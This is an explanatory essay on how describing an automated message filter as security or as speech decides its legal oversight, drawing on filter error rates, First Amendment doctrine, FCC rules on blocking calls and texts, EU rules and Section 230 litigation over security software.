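# How labelling an AI function as security or as speech decides its oversight

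## One filter, two descriptions

Most communication services run automated filters, software that scores each message, post or call and blocks, hides or flags the ones that score badly. Operators and governments describe these filters in two main ways. A security label, such as a mail provider's "stopping malware", presents the filter as protection against attack, fraud, abuse or danger. A speech label, such as a social network's "removing hate speech", presents it as a choice about expression. Identical software can carry either label, but the law often differs because legislatures have written separate rules for fraud, network protection and platforms, and someone has to decide which set covers a given filter. Each set has its own oversight regime, the rules that determine who reviews a decision, what the operator must disclose, what appeal exists and how strictly a court examines the result.

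Suppose a company that carries a billion messages a day uses a classifier, a program that learns from past examples to score each new message, and blocks every message that scores above a threshold. At first its engineers train the program on phishing, meaning messages that impersonate a bank or an employer to obtain passwords. Later they train the same program on false claims about an election, such as a wrong voting date. This changes the program's function, meaning what people use it to do in a given setting, but not the underlying technique.

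Under the first description, the company's security staff would normally run the filter, and fraud and network-protection law would apply. A telecommunications or data-protection authority might supervise it. The sender of a blocked message may get no notice and have no appeal beyond a web form, and will seldom learn which rule caught the message, because phishers could use that information to evade the filter. Under the second description, the company is doing content moderation, which means detecting, removing, demoting or restricting what its users post or send. In the European Union, the company then has duties under the Digital Services Act. The unofficial index *All DSA Articles* lists, among others, clear terms that state the moderation policy (Article 14), annual transparency reports (Article 15) and an explanation to the affected user (Article 17). Enarsson (2025), in *Transparent,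 Rapid and Contextualised?*, finds that the newer European rules in effect require a mix of automation and human oversight. The description also affects how closely courts review government involvement, since American courts defer to a government's judgments about national security but not to its judgments about which opinions may circulate.

An operator's choice of label doesn't automatically decide which oversight applies, because statutes have their own definitions and exceptions. A phishing block on a social network, for example, may fall partly under the moderation rules whatever the security team calls it.

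### How many blocks are wrong

The figures below are hypothetical. In both uses the classifier catches 95% of the bad messages and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the good ones. The two uses differ only in how common the bad messages are.

| Per day, out of one billion messages | Phishing | False election claims |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages that are bad | 1% | 0.01% |
| Bad messages | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
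| Bad messages blocked | 9,500,000 | 95,000 |
| Bad messages missed | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| Good messages blocked | 990,000 | 999,900 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | about 91% | about 9% |

A false positive is a lawful or harmless item that a filter blocks or flags. Both uses produce about a million of them a day, because nearly all traffic is good in either case and the filter errs on the same small fraction of it. But the second use produces far fewer correct blocks to weigh against them.

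*Precision* is the share of blocks that are correct, and *recall* is the share of bad items caught. If *p* is the share of traffic that is bad, *r* the recall and *f* the share of good items wrongly blocked, then precision equals *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, *f*(1 − *p*) is much larger than *rp*, and precision is low, unless *f* is tiny too. To raise the election filter's precision to 91%, the company would have to cut wrongful blocks from one good message in 1,000 to roughly one in 100,000.

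Security filters are error-prone too, and the security field recognised the problem long ago. Axelsson (1999) studied intrusion detection, software that watches a computer system for break-ins, and argued that false alarms were the factor limiting its performance. Intrusions are so rare among recorded events that a useful detector needs a false-alarm rate on the order of 1 in 100,000, which Axelsson thought perhaps unattainable. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) argues that a detection method built for a population in which about 5% of accounts are abusive would do much worse at finding child sexual abuse offenders, whose accounts are probably orders of magnitude rarer. Everyone would call both of those functions protective. Labelling a filter as security or as speech does not indicate how rare its target is, and so how many innocent people it flags for each guilty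 one.

Real services also miss far more than the invented one. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* measured how the social network Bluesky tags harmful posts.

The 2026 study found a precision of 0.837 but a recall of only 0.222 on a random sample of the public stream, so more than three quarters of the harmful posts went untagged. Precision also varied by category, from 0.937 for nudity to 0.667 for intolerance and 0.509 for rudeness. These differences may reflect how hard each category is to judge as well as how rare it is. An annotator can check whether a link leads to a counterfeit bank page, but two careful annotators may disagree about whether a post is rude. Election claims fall between these two cases, and the hypothetical figures don't account for that difficulty.

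Wrongly flagged messages are easier to audit than missed violations. As *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains, a reviewer can estimate precision by checking a random sample of what the filter flagged. Estimating recall requires searching through everything the filter let pass, where missed violations may be as rare as 1 in 1,000. In the invented election filter they are rarer still, about 1 in 200,000. A few hundred blocked messages would be enough to reveal the 9% figure, if the company had to hand them over.

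### Four bases for sorting a filter

Lawmakers and judges can classify a filter by its technique, its purpose, its attention to content or its effect. The phishing filter and the election filter work the same way, so classifying by technique would treat them alike. Their purposes differ, but the operator supplies most of the evidence of purpose, and a company can say, perhaps truthfully, that its election filter protects voters from foreign interference.

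A filter is content-based if its outcome depends on what a message says. A phishing filter that scores wording is content-based, just like the election filter, but one that only counts how many messages an address sends per minute is not. A filter's effect is what happens to people because of it, intended or not.

A filter might block a message that tells voters their polling place has moved and links to a page that collects passwords. The block's purpose is plainly security, but the blocked content is a false statement about an election. The effect is to protect the recipient from theft without suppressing anyone's political views. If the same filter blocks a county clerk's genuine notice that a polling place has moved, its technique, purpose and attention to content are unchanged, but voters miss official information. Nothing in the software determines which basis should count, so whoever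 writes or interprets the law has to choose.

### State action and levels of scrutiny

In the United States, much of that choice depends on the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". It binds the state, not private firms. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a private nonprofit that ran public-access television channels in Manhattan and had suspended people who aired a video there. The Court applied the state-action doctrine, its test for when a private body counts as government, and held that the nonprofit did not qualify. The majority wrote that the Free Speech Clause "prohibits only governmental abridgment of speech" (quoted in *Private Publishers Aren't State Actors*, Eric Goldman's blog, 2019).

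So the company in the example breaches no First Amendment right when it blocks a true statement about an election. The Amendment matters once a government orders, forbids or sets conditions on the filter. The company itself may then invoke it, since courts protect a private speaker's editorial judgment about what to include. A common carrier, which must carry everyone's lawful traffic on equal terms, has a weaker claim to that protection.

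Whether a law restricting speech survives a court challenge depends heavily on the level of scrutiny the court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Under intermediate scrutiny, a law stands if it advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Under rational-basis review, the most lenient level, the government needs little more than a sensible reason for the law.

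Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws and intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral ones. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the two in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). An Arizona town allowed political signs of up to 32 square feet but limited signs directing people to events, including church services, to six square feet. The town cited its appearance and traffic safety. The Court held that the code was content-based on its face because the limits depended on a sign's message, and that a benign motive could not change this. Defining speech by its "function or purpose" is also content-based. Rules based only on size, lighting or building materials would have been neutral. A law that looks neutral still counts as content-based if the government cannot justify it without reference to the speech's content, or adopted it because it disagreed with the message.

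A law that made carriers block any account sending 10,000 messages an hour would be content-neutral. A law that made them block false claims about elections would be content-based, and one that covered only claims that an election was stolen would discriminate by viewpoint, which the Court treats as worse. A law against phishing messages also defines speech by its purpose, but it is easier to defend because fraud is one of a few historic categories in which content-based restrictions do not automatically trigger strict scrutiny. False claims about elections do not fall into one of those categories merely because they are false. The law therefore treats filtering phishing and filtering false election claims differently because of the history of fraud law, and a legislature could not change that by renaming the second use "election security".

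In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court said that governments cannot use "mere labels" to take away First Amendment rights. Colorado had barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. It defended the ban, as applied to a counselor who only talked with clients, as a rule about "treatment". The Court said that First Amendment protection depends on whether the law in fact regulates speech in the case at hand. It sent the case back because the lower courts had used too lenient a test.

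A security justification can still affect how closely a court reviews a law that restricts speech. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. government defended a statute that would ban the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The government said the law would stop China from collecting the data of 170 million American users and from covertly manipulating what they saw. The Supreme Court found the data reason content-neutral, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. It concluded that Congress would have passed the statute for the data reason alone, so it didn't decide what level of scrutiny the manipulation reason would have required. The data reason lowered the level of scrutiny because it was unrelated to what anyone said on TikTok. The national-security setting made the Court more deferential in applying the test, and it gave the government's forecast of Chinese behaviour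 "substantial respect". It is doubtful how much this changed the result, since the appeals court had assumed strict scrutiny and also upheld the law.

### Security, safety and the act of naming a threat

"Security" has a narrower meaning among engineers. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, reserve it for protection against intentional attack and use "safety" for the avoidance of unintended harm. They illustrate the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. If noise garbles the message, Bob can detect the error using a checksum, a short number computed from the message. But an attacker, Eve, can alter the message and compute a new checksum, so Alice also needs an authentication code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob.

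Many people use "safety" more broadly. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* includes malicious use under the term, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds that researchers throughout the field use it to mean something like preventing or mitigating harm from AI systems. In this broad usage, which suits filters better, safety is protection against harm from any source, and security is the part of safety that deals with an adversary. Phishing always involves an adversary, but a wrong voting date may come from a hostile intelligence service or from a relative who misread a leaflet, and the classifier may give both messages the same score. "Election security" is therefore an accurate description of blocking phishing but a poor one of blocking wrong voting dates. The same ambiguity arises when an AI model refuses a request, because the person asking may be an attacker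 or merely curious.

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde shifted attention from threats themselves to "securitization", the process by which somebody turns an issue into a security matter. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises their view that security concerns survival and that speakers construct such concerns in military, environmental, economic, societal and political life. On their account, calling something a security matter is a speech act, an utterance that does something, as a promise does. The label is itself a claim to exceptional procedure, because a speaker who presents an issue as a threat to the existence of something valued wins support for "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind", a line from the book quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism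 and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*.

Securitization theory fits filters only loosely, because people don't claim that survival is at stake when they block a phishing message. Later work, often associated with the Paris School, instead studies routine bureaucratic practice and surveillance technology, which are closer to how a filter operates.

A standard objection concerns the audience. Drawing on the scholar Thierry Balzacq, E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* says the theory treats listeners as receptive and able only to accept or refuse, so the outcome seems to depend entirely on the speaker's words. Vuori gives context a larger role but still defends the speech-act reading, partly because it holds those who "speak security" responsible for doing so.

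TikTok's earlier history favours the objection. In August 2020 President Trump declared Chinese-owned apps a threat to national security and invoked emergency economic powers against TikTok's parent company. Federal courts blocked the resulting prohibitions before they took effect, finding that they exceeded those powers. The declaration had the form the theory describes, but the judges refused to allow the exceptional procedure. The ban that the Supreme Court upheld in 2025 rested on an act of Congress.

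## Blocking calls and texts

An American carrier's freedom to filter depends first on how the law classifies its service. The Communications Act divides services into two mutually exclusive kinds. A telecommunications service offers the public transmission of information the user chooses, between points the user chooses, without changing its form or content. An information service offers a capability for "storing, transforming, processing, retrieving" or otherwise handling information over a telecommunications link. Both definitions appear in the *Wireless Messaging Service Declaratory Ruling* (2018), a draft decision on text messages by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American carriers.

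A company that provides a telecommunications service is a common carrier under Title II of the Act. Its practices must be just and reasonable, and it may not discriminate unreasonably among customers. An information service falls under the lighter Title I, which does not impose those duties. Ordinary telephone calls are a telecommunications service, and email is an information service. Neither definition mentions fraud, spam or expression, but when the FCC had to classify text messages, the two sides argued largely about who should control the filters.

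### The dispute over text messages

In September 2007 the abortion-rights group NARAL Pro-Choice America asked Verizon Wireless for a short code, a five-digit number that people could text to sign up for the group's messages. Verizon refused, saying it did not serve groups whose content or agenda "may be seen as controversial or unsavory to any of our users" (Los Angeles Times, *Can you hear us now?*, 2007). The other carriers had accepted the programme, according to *Verizon Comes Close to Obstructing Political Speech and Activism* (Adams, 2007). Verizon reversed its decision after the New York Times reported the refusal, and a spokesman blamed "an incorrect interpretation of a dusty internal policy" (ABA Journal, *Verizon Does About Face on Abortion-Rights Campaign*). The messages would have gone only to people who had asked for them, so nobody could plausibly have called the refusal spam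 filtering.

That December the advocacy groups Public Knowledge and Free Press, with six others, petitioned the FCC to classify texting as a common-carrier service. In August 2015 Twilio, whose software lets businesses send texts in bulk, filed a second petition, complaining of "unfettered" blocking. Some of its customers said that carriers blocked their texts without notice or explanation. Opponents replied that Twilio earned more when its customers sent more messages.

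The FCC denied both petitions on 12 December 2018. The vote was 3 to 1 on party lines, according to Techdirt's *FCC Does Wireless Carriers Another Favor By Reclassifying Text Messages* (2018). The FCC's *Petitions for Declaratory Ruling on Regulatory Status of Wireless Messaging Service* (2019) classifies texts as an information service because of how the network processes them in transit. A messaging centre stores a text while the recipient's phone is off and forwards it later, much as a mail server does. Carriers also split long texts into segments and shrink photos to suit the receiving phone. Twilio argued that these functions merely support transmission. The Act excludes functions used to manage a telecommunications service from its definition of an information service, but the FCC read that exclusion as covering carriers' internal operations, not features customers value. Public Knowledge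 warned that by this reasoning arguably no modern service would count as telecommunications, according to CommLawBlog's *Possible Ramifications for TCPA After FCC Reclassification of Text Messages* (2019).

In addition to its reasoning about technique, the FCC gave a policy reason that concerned purpose. It said common-carrier status would "open the floodgates to unwanted messages". It pointed to voice calls, where it generally treated blocking as unlawful except in specific circumstances, and where Americans had received about 30 billion robocalls in 2017. In its draft, the FCC also compared estimated spam rates of 2.8% for texts and over 50% for email. Both rates came from CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association.

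Two commissioners described the decision in opposite terms. Chairman Ajit Pai said the agency was standing with consumers against spam and scam texts (quoted in Axios, *FCC ruling gives wireless providers more power to block messages*, 2018). Jessica Rosenworcel, who dissented, said the decision gave consumers "no new ability to prevent robotexts" and let carriers "censor the very content" of messages (quoted in CommLawBlog, *FCC Classifies Texting as an Information Service*, 2019).

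### Whether carriers needed the classification

The spam rates do not support the FCC's conclusion. Email, which had by far the higher rate, is the standard example of an information service, as Free Press (2018) pointed out. Texts had no formal classification during the years when carriers kept spam low. The 2.8% rate for texts is some evidence that carriers could filter well under that uncertainty, but not of what would have happened under common-carrier status. The FCC also did not specify whether the rates counted all spam sent or only spam that got past the filters, and these are very different measures.

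In *Reply to Oppositions of Public Knowledge*, the group's lawyer, Bergmayer (2019), argued that common carriers may not block arbitrary messages but may block those that are harmful or that the recipient doesn't want. He noted that only months earlier, CTIA had told the FCC that carriers should have permission, and legal protection, to block illegal robocalls on the voice network, which was a common-carrier service. The Free Press letter quoted a 2015 FCC statement that nothing in the Act stopped carriers from offering blocking technology to customers who chose to use it.

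CTIA made a better argument for the other side, warning that under Title II spammers would bring "endless challenges" to filtering practices and carriers would lose the flexibility to respond to new threats. A carrier that has to justify each rule change to a regulator or a court will probably adapt more slowly than a spammer does. But the FCC could have reduced both the delay and the legal risk by promising carriers immunity for reasonable filters, as it did for voice calls soon afterwards.

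The FCC expected market pressure to prevent abuse, because carriers wanted to keep customers who could switch to another carrier or to an app such as WhatsApp. It also relied on the Federal Trade Commission to pursue deceptive practices and on antitrust law to cover attacks on competitors. In its draft, the FCC cited the NARAL episode as reassurance because Verizon had "corrected course". But Verizon did so after a national newspaper took up the story, and a small charity or clinic can't count on such coverage. After the ruling, neither the First Amendment nor the Communications Act's ban on unreasonable discrimination would stop a carrier from refusing another group's text programme because the group was controversial.

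### How carriers may block voice calls

Voice calls are a fair test of the FCC's premise because ordinary telephone service kept its common-carrier status. The agency began loosening the rules before it ruled on texts. In November 2017 it let carriers block calls that appeared to come from numbers that could not have made them, such as invalid or unassigned ones. At that stage it only encouraged carriers to offer a simple way to fix mistakes. In June 2019, six months after the text ruling, it went much further and let carriers enrol customers by default in programmes that block "unwanted" calls based on "reasonable analytics", according to the National Law Review. The FCC (2020) then adopted a safe harbour, which protects carriers from liability for blocking calls if they meet certain conditions, and the FCC (2021) extended it to some network-wide blocking.

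Suppose a clinic makes 2,000 automated calls one morning to remind patients of appointments, and a carrier mistakes them for a scam. The rules in the eCFR, the federal government's online edition of its regulations, set out the process that follows.

1. The recipient's carrier analyses the calls. Its analytics must aim to identify unwanted calls and must take account of caller ID authentication, a technical check on whether the number shown is genuine, where that is available. The rules do not prescribe an algorithm.
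2. The carrier must apply its analytics in a "non-discriminatory, competitively neutral manner". It may not add a charge to customers' bills for blocking, and it must let them opt out and give them enough information to decide.
3. When it blocks a reminder, the carrier must immediately return a code to the caller's end of the line.
4. The clinic can complain, free of charge, to a contact point listed on the carrier's website. If the complaint is credible and the carrier agrees that it made a mistake, it must promptly stop blocking that number.

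A carrier can also block calls without giving customers an opt-out, but only if the calls belong to a pattern that is "highly likely to be illegal", rather than merely unwanted. People must oversee the process, and the carrier must stop blocking as soon as it knows that the calls are probably lawful. Carriers may never use these powers to block a 911 call.

For years, the notice in step 3 could leave callers unaware that analytics had blocked their calls, because an interim rule let carriers return a general code, 603, with the status "Decline". TCN, a company that supplies calling software, told the FCC that it spent 10 to 20 hours diagnosing a single wrongful block and finding the right carrier to ask about it. The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025) therefore required carriers to use a new code, 603+, on internet-based phone networks by 25 March 2026.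 The code carries the words "Network Blocked" and contact details for a complaint. Carriers must send it only for blocks based on analytics, not for those based on a do-not-originate list, which contains numbers that should never place calls.

Some blocking is now compulsory. In September 2025 the FCC notified a provider called Belthrough that it was carrying suspected illegal robocalls, some of which impersonated banks and border officials. The FCC issued an initial finding in February 2026 and a final order in March, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026). Every carrier that took traffic directly from Belthrough then had to block all of it. Belthrough had two chances to respond, but the order also cut off any lawful calls its customers were sending through it, and the rules give those customers no hearing beforehand.

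So carriers can block calls on a large scale without giving up common-carrier status, and the FCC's claim that texts needed a different classification looks weak. It is harder to say which approach stops more fraud. In 2025 the FCC cited $850 million in reported annual losses to phone-call fraud and an industry estimate of 13 spam or fraud calls per American per month. Text fraud also persists under the information-service classification. The Federal Trade Commission reported that people lost $470 million in 2024 to scams that began with a text, about five times the reported losses in 2020.

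### What a wrongly blocked sender can demand

Text senders have some protection. When the FCC required mobile carriers in 2023 to block texts from certain numbers that should never send any, it also required them to provide a contact point for senders who can document that a carrier blocked their messages by mistake. The main federal protections compare as follows.

| | Wrongly blocked caller | Wrongly blocked texter |
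|---|---|---|
| Class of service | Telecommunications | Information |
| When the carrier may block | In circumstances the FCC permits or requires | At its own discretion, or when the FCC requires it |
| Notice to the sender | Immediate code if analytics caused the block | The rule covers calls only |
| Complaint | Free contact point, with a status update within 24 hours | Contact point, if the sender can document the block |
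| Record for the recipient | On request, a list of calls blocked in the past 28 days under an opt-in or opt-out programme | The rule covers calls only |

The biggest practical difference between blocking calls and blocking texts is notice. If a clinic's reminder call is blocked, the clinic should receive a code giving the cause and a contact, but if its reminder text is blocked, it may have to discover and prove the blocking itself. Callers still have limited recourse, because the carrier that blocked the call also decides whether the block was a mistake. A carrier that stays within the safe harbour isn't liable for its errors under the Communications Act, so the caller gets a correction but no damages under that Act.

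Common-carrier status alone did not give callers their notice and complaint rights. Congress required "transparency and effective redress" for blocked callers in the TRACED Act, a 2019 law against robocalls. Nor does information-service status prevent the FCC from helping texters. In the 2018 ruling, the FCC distinguished between being subject to its regulation and being subject to common-carrier regulation, and it kept its licensing powers over the airwaves that texts use. Under the classification, however, a phone company needs a legal basis to block a call but can block a text unless a rule forbids it.

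The same text message can also fall into a different category when the law regulates its sender. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts automated calls made without the recipient's consent, and the FCC has long counted texts as calls under the Act. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft for its meeting of 30 September, uses "robocall" for autodialled texts as well as calls. Whether consent is required also depends on the message's purpose. Since 2015 banks have not needed consent for certain automated warnings about fraud or identity theft, provided they use a number the customer gave them. The draft would relax that exemption so that banks could alert customers more easily.

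### Internet traffic in the United States and Europe

The FCC classified broadband internet access as an information service in the 2000s, a telecommunications service in 2015, an information service again in 2017 and a telecommunications service again in 2024. The 2024 order banned providers from blocking lawful content, with an exception for reasonable network management. On 2 January 2025, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit set that order aside. It held that broadband providers offer an information service and that the FCC therefore had no authority to impose the ban as a common-carrier rule.

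The judges reached that answer without deferring to the FCC. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court had told courts to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, so an agency that reclassifies a service can no longer expect judges to accept any reasonable reading. The Sixth Circuit's decision leaves the classification of calls unchanged and does not directly concern texts, though its broad view of information services is consistent with the 2018 ruling. *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) allows trial courts hearing private lawsuits to reject the FCC's interpretation of a statute. In principle, a blocked texter could now ask a trial judge to decide independently whether texting is a telecommunications service.

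Federal law does not require an American broadband provider that blocks a website to show that it did so for security. Some states have their own rules, and California bans the blocking of lawful content. By contrast, the European Union's Open Internet Regulation of 2015 forbids internet providers to block, slow or discriminate against particular content, applications or services. It allows exceptions for complying with other laws, dealing with congestion, and preserving the security and integrity of the network, its services and users' devices. A provider may rely on an exception only as far and for as long as necessary.

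National regulators apply the security exception under guidelines from their joint body, BEREC. The guidelines list threats such as floods of traffic meant to disable a system, forged network addresses and the spread of malicious software. A provider may block addresses that are known sources of attack, or close a network port that endangers security. It may monitor traffic continuously in the background, but it should begin blocking only when it detects a concrete threat. BEREC recognises that providers could use the broad term "security" to get round the ban, so it tells regulators to ask for a justification where necessary.

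Malware fits that exception because it attacks the user's device. A phishing page that only persuades someone to type in a password is a harder case. The provider could argue that blocking the page protects the bank's online service, but the network and the device are working normally, and the thief relies on the page's content to deceive the reader. A law or court order requiring the block would give the provider a firmer basis.

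The regulation covers internet access, so it does not govern ordinary calls and texts. A European carrier that wants to read texts to find scams must follow the confidentiality rules of the ePrivacy Directive, which are also at issue in the dispute over scanning private messages for abuse material. Those rules generally require the users' consent or a specific legal basis, so a genuine security purpose may not be enough to let a carrier read the content.

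### AI scam detection

American rules on call blocking apply to AI without mentioning it. A machine-learning model and a hand-written list of suspicious calling patterns can both count as "reasonable analytics", with the same notice and complaint duties. The FCC (2025) proposed in October that blocking analytics should also consider whether a call began abroad. That might help to catch foreign scam centres, but relatives and businesses overseas would be rated more suspicious simply for calling from abroad. The FCC (2026) has concentrated on upstream providers. In July it proposed stricter filing duties for its Robocall Mitigation Database, and a provider that the agency removes from that database can no longer take part in American phone networks.

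A carrier's network filter usually works from patterns such as call volume and duration. Federal wiretap law restricts a carrier's monitoring of what callers say, but one party to a call can generally consent to interception, although California and some other states require everyone's consent. These rules favour software on the handset. Google's Scam Detection for Pixel phones, which reached American users in 2025, analyses a call on the device and warns the owner if the conversation resembles a known fraud. The owner has to turn it on, and the phone beeps to alert the other person. The tool does not block calls, so the owner can continue the conversation after a false warning. The FCC's blocking rules apply to voice providers, so a phone maker that offers such a tool does not have to give the suspected caller a code or a contact point.

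India regulates the sender more tightly. Its telecoms regulator, TRAI, requires businesses to register their sender names and message templates, and carriers must block commercial texts containing web links that the sender has not registered. In February 2025 TRAI told carriers to look for unregistered telemarketers by their behaviour, such as unusually high call volumes, very short calls or few incoming calls. It also lowered the threshold for action against an unregistered sender from ten complaints in seven days to five in ten days, and cut the time limit for acting from 30 days to five.

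Bharti Airtel, one of India's largest carriers, introduced an AI system in September 2024 that marks suspicious calls and texts for all its customers, who don't have to sign up. Airtel said the system processed 2.5 billion calls a day and identified 100 million of them, or 4%, as potential spam. For texts the figures were 1.5 billion and 3 million, or 0.2%. These figures don't show how many of the flagged calls and texts were actually spam. If just 1% of the flagged calls were legitimate, Airtel would be wrongly putting spam warnings on a million calls a day. Those calls still ring, but people are less likely to answer them. In May 2025 Airtel went beyond warnings and began blocking web pages it judged malicious, whether customers reached them from a text, an email or a messaging app.

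## Spam filters and moderation in American platform law

Phone companies have a default federal duty to carry calls. Email providers, social networks and makers of security software have no such duty, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 also shields them from many lawsuits over what they block. Congress wrote this protection mainly to help parents keep pornography away from children, but courts have since applied it to virus scanners, spam folders and deleted posts.

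### Two immunities for filtering

Before 1996, an online service could increase its legal risk by filtering. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York held that a service that left its users' posts alone was not responsible for them. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York state court held that Prodigy, by screening posts, had become responsible for the ones it missed. Congress overruled the Prodigy decision with Section 230, as Judge Schroeder recounts in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019). Section 230(c)(2), which deals with filtering, has two paragraphs.

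| | Paragraph (A) | Paragraph (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Protected conduct | Restricting access to material | Giving others "the technical means to restrict access" to it |
| Good faith | Required | Not mentioned |
| Typical defendant | A social network that deletes posts | A company that sells a virus scanner |
| Material covered | Whatever the provider or user "considers to be" on the statute's list | The same material |

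The list in paragraph (A) covers "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, excessively violent, harassing, or otherwise objectionable" material, whether or not the Constitution protects it. Section 230(c)(1) separately forbids courts to treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided, and defendants often rely on it to defend removals as well.

Section 230's list of material that companies may block does not mention spam or malware. A company that blocks a virus gets immunity only if the virus counts as "harassing" or "otherwise objectionable", the same words that cover a social network's removal of an insult. Judge Schroeder thought that spam, malware and adware were close enough to harassing material to qualify. The law therefore has no separate category for security work. This mostly helps security companies, since they need to prove only that they considered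 a program objectionable, not that it was dangerous. But it also leaves judges without a security standard to apply when someone accuses a vendor of blocking a program for the wrong reasons.

### Security vendors and their competitors

Zango made software that let people watch films and play games free in return for seeing advertisements. The security company Kaspersky classed the software as adware and blocked it. Zango sued, arguing that Section 230 protected only businesses that give people access to the internet or its content. In *Zango v. Kaspersky Lab* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, disagreed. It held that a security vendor is an "interactive computer service" under the statute and supplies "technical means" under paragraph (B) even if the vendor, rather than the user, picks what to block. Zango had waived any argument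 that its software was not objectionable, so the court did not decide how far a vendor's discretion went. Judge Fisher, concurring, worried that an unlimited reading would let a company block material to hurt competitors or "merely at its malicious whim".

The court faced that problem ten years later. Enigma and Malwarebytes both sell security software, and for eight years neither flagged the other's products. In late 2016 Malwarebytes widened its definition of a "potentially unwanted program" to include programs that, by its account, users did not seem to like. Its scanner then began flagging Enigma's two most popular products. Users who tried to download one saw a security warning, and Enigma alleged that the scanner also stopped the download. Enigma sued, calling the new definition a pretext for taking its customers. The trial judge read *Zango* as giving vendors complete discretion and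 dismissed the case.

The Ninth Circuit reversed by two votes to one. Judge Schroeder, writing for the majority, held that "otherwise objectionable" does not cover software that a company objects to because it benefits a competitor. The majority based this limit on the goals Congress listed in the statute, which include preserving a competitive market and increasing users' control over what they receive. The phrase itself does not require the limit. The majority also refused Enigma's request to confine the phrase to sexual or violent material. Judge Rawlinson dissented, arguing that the statute protects the blocking of anything the provider considers objectionable and that, if this is too broad, only Congress can fix it.

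The dissent is more convincing on the wording of "objectionable". But Rawlinson quotes paragraph (A) without the words "in good faith", the statute's one express test of motive. The majority did not rely on those words either. It put its limit in the definition of objectionable material, which both paragraphs share, so the limit also binds vendors who rely on paragraph (B), which does not require good faith. The Supreme Court declined to hear Malwarebytes's appeal in October 2020.

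*Asurvio v. Malwarebytes* (2020) shows that immunity can now depend on whether the two companies are competitors. Asurvio sold software that finds and updates drivers, the small programs that let a computer run its printer or graphics card. Malwarebytes flagged the software as potentially unwanted. Asurvio argued that it competed with Malwarebytes just as Enigma did. The judge, whom the Ninth Circuit had reversed in *Enigma*, found that a driver updater and a malware scanner were not direct competitors, and he upheld Malwarebytes's immunity.

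Together the two decisions put security vendors in a difficult position. One common fraud is the fake virus scanner, which reports infections that don't exist and charges the victim to remove them. Its maker can claim to compete with a real security company much more easily than the maker of a driver updater can. Malwarebytes accused Enigma of scaring people into buying its products, which Enigma denied. The court could not settle the point because at that stage it had to assume that Enigma's allegations were true.

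Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University who was one of the lawyers for a group of cybersecurity law professors in *Enigma*, thinks this makes the immunity far less useful. In *Court Blows Up Gmail's Section 230 Protection*, he argues that without a quick way out of a lawsuit, people whose material a filter blocks can tie up its operator in long and costly litigation on thin allegations, and he gives *Enigma* as an example. The majority replied that people who choose a security product trust it to block what they would want blocked. They would not expect it to block useful software to stifle competition, and they would have less reason to use filters if the law protected vendors who did so.

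Both arguments have merit. A sudden change of criteria that catches a rival's best-selling products deserves some explanation, and under the dissent's reading no court could require one. But a vendor that loses immunity faces expensive litigation even if it did nothing wrong. Enigma sued in early 2017, and in 2023 the parties were still arguing over whether its complaint stated a valid claim. A more recent ruling, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026), makes the first decision on immunity more important. Writing for a Ninth Circuit panel, Nguyen dismissed Meta's immediate appeals from orders that had denied it Section 230 protection. A company denied immunity will usually have to keep litigating in the trial court before it can appeal the denial.

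### Whether "threat" is a statement of fact

When Enigma's suit returned to the trial court, the main dispute was whether Malwarebytes's labels were statements of fact or opinions. Enigma's main federal claim was false advertising, which requires a false statement of fact. The trial judge treated the labels as opinions and dismissed the case a second time. In June 2023 the Ninth Circuit again reversed by two votes to one. It held that when a security company calls a competitor's program "malicious" or a "threat", customers can reasonably take that as a claim of fact, because experts can examine whether a program harms a computer. It held that "potentially unwanted program" was only an opinion. The dissenting judge, Patrick Bumatay, warned that security companies would now risk liability whenever a court disagreed with their classification of a program.

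A security label can therefore expose a company to a kind of review that a vaguer label avoids. A vendor that tells users a program is a threat may have to show evidence, whereas "we don't recommend this program" is hard to prove wrong. The decision gives vendors a reason to choose softer words, which is harmful if users ignore soft warnings about dangerous programs.

### Gmail and political fundraising

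Spam filtering is a harder case than virus scanning because much of what it catches is harmless. A spam filter stops phishing, but it also stops lawful messages that many recipients find annoying, including requests for political donations.

Google (2023) said in a court filing that Gmail's filter uses thousands of signals, including how often an address sends mail, how much it sends, and the history of complaints about its domain. The most important signal is users marking messages as spam. Google advises bulk senders to keep such complaints below 0.10% of their messages and to avoid ever reaching 0.30%.

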